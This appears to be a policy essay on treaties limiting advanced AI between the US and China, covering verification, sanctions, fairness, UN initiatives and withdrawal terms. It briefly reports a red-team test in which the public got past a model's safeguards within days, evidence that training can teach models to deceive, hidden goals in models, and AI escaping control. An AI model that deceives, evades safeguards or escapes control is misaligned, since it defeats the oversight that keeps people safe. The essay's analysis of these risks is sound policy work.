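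Publication is easy to detect because everyone can see it, but theft is much harder to judge. A developer may not know that someone has stolen its weights, and a government that wanted to give a model to an ally could leave a server badly protected and then report a theft. Inspectors could show that the ally had the model, but not that anyone had supplied it on purpose.

Distillation leaves traces in the records of the company whose model answers the questions, but these look much like the records of ordinary customers, especially if the questions come through thousands of accounts. Inspectors would have to read private conversations to find them. The training that follows may also use too little compute to need permission under the treaty. Baker and colleagues warn that most of their methods would miss projects this small. Few people need to know about such projects, so few could inform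 on them, and the chips involved hardly affect a data centre's power use.

A non-proliferation treaty is politically easier than a cap on development but harder to verify, except where it bans publication. States would have less temptation to cheat, which partly makes up for the weaker verification. Governments could also check developers' precautions instead of searching for copies of a model. Inspectors could confirm that a developer encrypts its weights, lets only a few employees handle them and restricts how much data can leave the building. Employees could report whether the company follows those rules in practice. These checks would not stop a government from authorising a transfer itself, so spies would still have to look for the model in other countries.

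### What inspectors could use today

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, sales records and site visits | Usable now | Can miss smuggled and hidden chips |
| Satellites and power records | Usable now for about 10,000 chips or more | Unreliable at around 1,000 chips |
| Interviews, informants and spies | Usable now | Nobody knows how often they would succeed |
| Switching chips off under guard | Usable now | The owner loses the use of the chips |
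| Re-running samples of training | Needs research | A developer might fabricate records |
| Power sensors and taps on cables | Needs research | Sensors miss small violations, and both sides must trust the devices |
| Chips that record their own work | Needs research | Attackers may break the security features |

Chips that keep a signed record of their work would give inspectors the clearest view, but they are the furthest from being trustworthy. They depend on security features that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official rating. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five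 years. Models such as Mythos could help designers find flaws sooner, but they would also help attackers.

Some of the technology already exists in a simpler form. Britain's AI Security Institute has used chips with these features in a pilot project with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The pilot worked, but the partners wanted it to succeed, so it does not show that the method would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

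If the US and China signed a cap now, they would have to rely on the methods in the top half of the table. Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors permanently at the sites and switching off any chips whose use could not be verified. Switched-off chips are easy to check and reveal no secrets, but the lost computing power would be very expensive for companies. American sceptics who expect China to cheat would probably accept nothing looser, so both countries have a reason to fund better methods before they need them.

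### Safety research that rivals can share

Verification tools are the safest subject for joint work. Engineers have to share the designs anyway, because neither country would install a device whose design the other kept secret. A tamper-proof device also does not make anyone's AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* also finds verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation. Working on common rules for isolating AI agents during tests would also be fairly safe. A laboratory could describe how to cut test machines off from the internet without disclosing how it trained the agents, though it might not want to reveal which of its barriers had failed.

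Research into how models work internally is riskier to share. It may help a developer find a hidden goal in a model, but it can also show why the model fails at a task and how to improve it. Methods for making models follow instructions carry a similar risk. The two governments could share findings about the dangers, such as evidence that a common training method teaches models to deceive, and keep private the methods that make models more useful.

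The two countries could begin with a joint trial of re-running. Each would train a small model from published data and code, to avoid exposing commercial secrets, and the other would try to confirm the training record by re-running it. Engineers would then falsify parts of the record to see whether the inspectors noticed. If the inspectors missed too much, both governments would know not to base a treaty on that method yet.

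## Bringing in other states and providing for exit

Dangerous AI could spread even if the United States and China kept an agreement perfectly, because other states could build, host or publish it. The UN panel estimates that about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the two countries, far more than a training run of 10^24 operations would need. Any state with chips can also run the open models that people have already downloaded.

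MIRI describes other ways outsiders could undermine a treaty. A laboratory could move its banned research to a country that nobody inspects. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants would matter. Companies outside the treaty could also undercut those inside, which would then press their governments to withdraw.

### Which states could block a treaty

The states that supply the chip industry, especially Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, could do the most to help or hinder a treaty at the start. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print chips. If one of these governments let its companies sell freely to buyers outside the treaty, it would weaken the treaty's supply controls.

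They probably wouldn't defy Washington and Beijing together. Their chip industries rely on American technology, and both Korean memory makers have large factories in China. But they would lose sales, so they could reasonably ask for compensation and a say in the rules.

Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing would not accept it signing as a state. But the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites, under an agreement that includes the United States, even though it stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1971. Inspectors could enter TSMC's factories on similar terms, though Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors.

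The Gulf states have money and cheap energy for data centres, but they depend on foreign chips, and Washington has required licences for the best ones since 2023. Their main leverage is the threat to buy from China instead. They would lose that leverage if the United States and China restricted sales together.

France matters because Mistral AI, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, developers who wanted open weights would turn to Mistral, and more investors might put money into it. France also refused to join the NPT, which the superpowers wrote, until 1992.

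India has fewer advanced chips but many engineers, a huge market and influence among developing countries. It never signed the NPT. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted it from the usual ban on nuclear trade with states that reject full inspections. India had lost decades of nuclear trade by refusing to sign, but the exemption let it buy foreign reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons. An Indian government might expect that refusing to join an AI treaty would eventually win it a similar exemption.

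Russia is already short of advanced chips, so withholding them would change little. It could shelter hackers or publish stolen weights, and it can veto UN sanctions. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Russia could likewise block any enforcement that relied on the Security Council, so the treaty's members should agree on penalties among themselves.

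### Benefits, supply restrictions and sanctions

MIRI proposes to bring in other states by giving members benefits and putting states that stay out at a disadvantage. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer ones would get technical help. Monitoring costs are hardest for small countries to bear, so the founders would pay much of them early on. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, fund the regular budget.

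Non-members would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, and could add sanctions and visa bans. A "do-not-assist" rule would apply to members' citizens abroad, so an American who went to teach banned research in a non-member state could face arrest.

If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy the project. These rules would apply to everyone, including states that never signed.

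MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. MIRI also argues that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. By that standard, a policy that fails even once is inadequate, which explains why the plan's last step is force.

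A treaty that only restricted the spread of dangerous models could carry milder penalties. One more government with a strong hacking model would make other countries less safe, but they could survive it. Trade penalties would probably be enough in most cases, and more states would join a treaty that did not threaten their data centres.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Members stopped trading in these chemicals with non-members, gave developing countries extra time, and in 1990 agreed on a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and nearly every state is now a member.

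Industry could replace those chemicals at a bearable cost, which made the offer easier to accept. The nearest substitute for a powerful open-weight model is cheap access to a closed model on someone else's servers. Because the supplier could cut off access at any time, a defence ministry would be less willing than a hospital to accept this substitute.

### Fairness

The main complaint against the NPT is that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, a division the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. An AI non-proliferation treaty would create a similar division, with the US and China as the two privileged states.

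The complaint is stronger for AI in one respect. A country without nuclear weapons can still become rich, and the NPT promises it civilian reactors. But the AI model that is best at finding flaws in software may also be the best at writing it, so a country without that model could lose income as well as military power. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants countries exposed to the technology to have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

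Poorer countries nevertheless have a strong interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Hackers with a free and powerful model could do great damage where there are so few defenders. Many small states accepted the NPT partly because it restrained their neighbours, and they could similarly accept an AI treaty that restrained criminals.

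That leaves open who should draw the line. Washington and Beijing could set it just below the models their own companies want to sell. The draft by Scher and colleagues looks more equal because its training limit applies to everyone, but owners would keep models trained before it took effect, so the leaders would keep much of their lead. Only council members would have a veto, and other states could join the council's discussions only by invitation.

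Two changes would make non-proliferation easier to justify. The United States and China could apply the same rule on publishing to their own companies and guarantee other members access to closed models on equal terms. They could also hold back each dangerous model for a fixed time, say two years, instead of indefinitely. By then defenders might have repaired most of the software flaws it could exploit. A fixed delay would be less suitable for models that help make biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences could take much longer to develop.

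### What other governments and the UN want

Other governments have mostly asked for testing, incident reports and help in using AI, and none of their main initiatives would ban the transfer of dangerous models. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its signatories want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The signatories include the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, two of the states whose cooperation a treaty would need.

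Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not define the levels. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 who first endorsed it. By November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore, a small state, joined because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore require international cooperation.

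President Emmanuel Macron of France followed with the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 from the AI industry. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control.

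On open weights, the developers only "acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards and say they want to preserve the benefits of publishing. This is unsurprising, since Mistral and Hugging Face both signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks force. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. If the European Union adopted this requirement, the call would have force, because few AI companies could do without the European market.

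At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Gill describes it as a structure to help countries build their own safety systems. It would not be a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

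Many developing countries want more computing power as well as more safety. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools could fit within a treaty that restricts where chips go, because inspectors can watch a few large, declared sites more easily than hundreds of small ones. Washington and Beijing could supply the pools on condition that their hosts joined the treaty and accepted inspections.

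Britain hopes to produce a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Only the last relates to non-proliferation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute, a benefit that many governments could not easily provide for themselves.

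The G20 is a promising place for such talks because it includes the United States, China, France, India, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, but Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union. The timetable is also slow, as Burnham wants an agreement at the November 2027 leaders' summit but admits that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

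### Starting with two or with many

In February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in Paris calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). When negotiations start with many countries, the text tends to be vague because it has to suit them all, and a leading AI power can still stay away, as the United States did. A call for open AI could even make non-proliferation harder, since it gives governments an argument for publishing model weights.

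The United States is unlikely to accept rules that come from the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, warned at a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China might never begin if they waited for all UN members to agree.

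If the first agreement includes only the US and China, the countries left out might respond by building frontier AI together. Yoshua Bengio and others already urged mid-sized economies to do this in a 2025 proposal, described in Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), warning that they will otherwise have to choose between "dependence and weakness". A US-China treaty that offered these countries neither access nor a voice would strengthen that argument.

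Some agreements could include all states from the start. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei told the Security Council that countries should begin with narrow agreements that all can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced these weapons, so they would give up little by signing. The ban would achieve more if it also required states to make developers test whether their models can help develop such weapons.

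It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Washington and Beijing could settle the rule on publishing and transferring dangerous models, since it would fail if either stayed out. They should consult the chip suppliers and France before finishing the text, while a wider group works on tests and definitions of incidents. After the superpowers presented their joint draft of the nuclear treaty in 1967, other states won the addition of a promise of disarmament talks, regular review conferences and a limit on how long the treaty would last.

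### When the limits should end

The 1967 draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. Italy and others did not want to give up the bomb forever, so the final treaty was set to last 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent.

An AI treaty needs an answer to the same question, especially if it limits development. A cap that prevents a catastrophe may also delay new medicines, and it would lose its purpose if researchers learned how to build advanced AI safely. Finke examined eight treaties or treaty systems, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none states the conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has succeeded.

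Finke considers a cap on training compute that China and the members of NATO have signed. The parties would raise the cap in steps as the danger fell, and Finke proposes four tests for the condition that triggers each step:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should be met only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent it.
- **Verifiability.** All parties should be able to tell whether it has been met.
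- **Sovereignty.** A state that changes its mind about AI should still have a plausible way out.
- **Precedent.** Similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

The table gives Finke's grades for five possible conditions.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
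| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grade for verifying an absence of incidents seems too high. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed days to work out who was behind the July 2026 break-in, and Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

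Readiness is the most accurate condition, but nobody knows how to define it. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If states had relied on the first result, they would have relaxed the treaty's limits too soon.

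Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about keeping their freedom and less about judging the risk correctly. Trump would probably prefer a fixed date for that reason.

### A five-year term

Finke recommends that the limits apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would then have to approve them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

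The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too fast to follow that order, so Finke would impose the limits first and defer only the conditions for lifting them.

The plan is weakest at the end of the five years. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to end. Companies that expected this would prepare to restart as soon as the treaty ended. The parties could reduce the risk by making extension automatic unless most of them voted against it, but governments that cared most about their freedom would then be less willing to sign. A five-year term, like the pause in Plan A, would also last longer than cooperation does in Gan's example.

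### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a member leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the limits by the time the outsider could start training. If the notice period were a year, the outsider might overtake the member before the member could leave.

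Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The calculation also assumes a limit so high that an outsider would need a large new data centre to reach it. Scher and colleagues propose a lower limit, which an outsider could reach much sooner with 1,000 chips in an ordinary building.

MIRI wants a much slower exit because it sees the departing member as the main danger. A state that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence. The coalition could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI expects members to hold most of the world's AI hardware, so it has good reason to worry more about states that leave than about states that never joined. Finke's coalition of NATO and China would leave out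 Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which makes a threat from outside more plausible.

The MIRI rule seems unlikely to work against the United States or China, because either could refuse to give up its chips, and forcing it to do so could lead to war. In practice, the rule would make leaving hard only for weaker members.

### Whether easy exit helps or harms

An exit clause makes joining less frightening for a government that does not know how dangerous or valuable AI will become. It can also make the treaty less reliable. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then changed its mind just before the three months' notice ran out. In 2003 it again announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the original notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal as valid.

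If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties normally rules out withdrawal, but a state can still argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this argument might apply if an outsider were close to overtaking the members. A government that believes its survival is at stake may leave regardless of what the treaty says, and the other members are better off if it does so openly.

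For a cap between the United States and China, a short notice period may be less harmful than it seems. If one country announced its departure, the other could give notice the same day. Both could then resume training at the same time, so neither would gain a head start except from preparations it had already made. Four months' notice would also cover the two-month delay in restarting that Gan considers. It is therefore reasonable to accept fairly easy exit in order to get both countries to sign.

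Under a non-proliferation treaty, notice of withdrawal offers less protection. A member could publish a dangerous model the day it left, and nobody could recall it. The other members could use the four months to repair their software, but they could not prepare for every use of the model.

The exit clause should also address O'Keefe's worry that states might collect their benefits and then leave. It could require a departing member to disable or return its chips, with inspectors watching, before the withdrawal takes effect. That would not work for model weights, since the government could keep a copy, so members should never hand those over.
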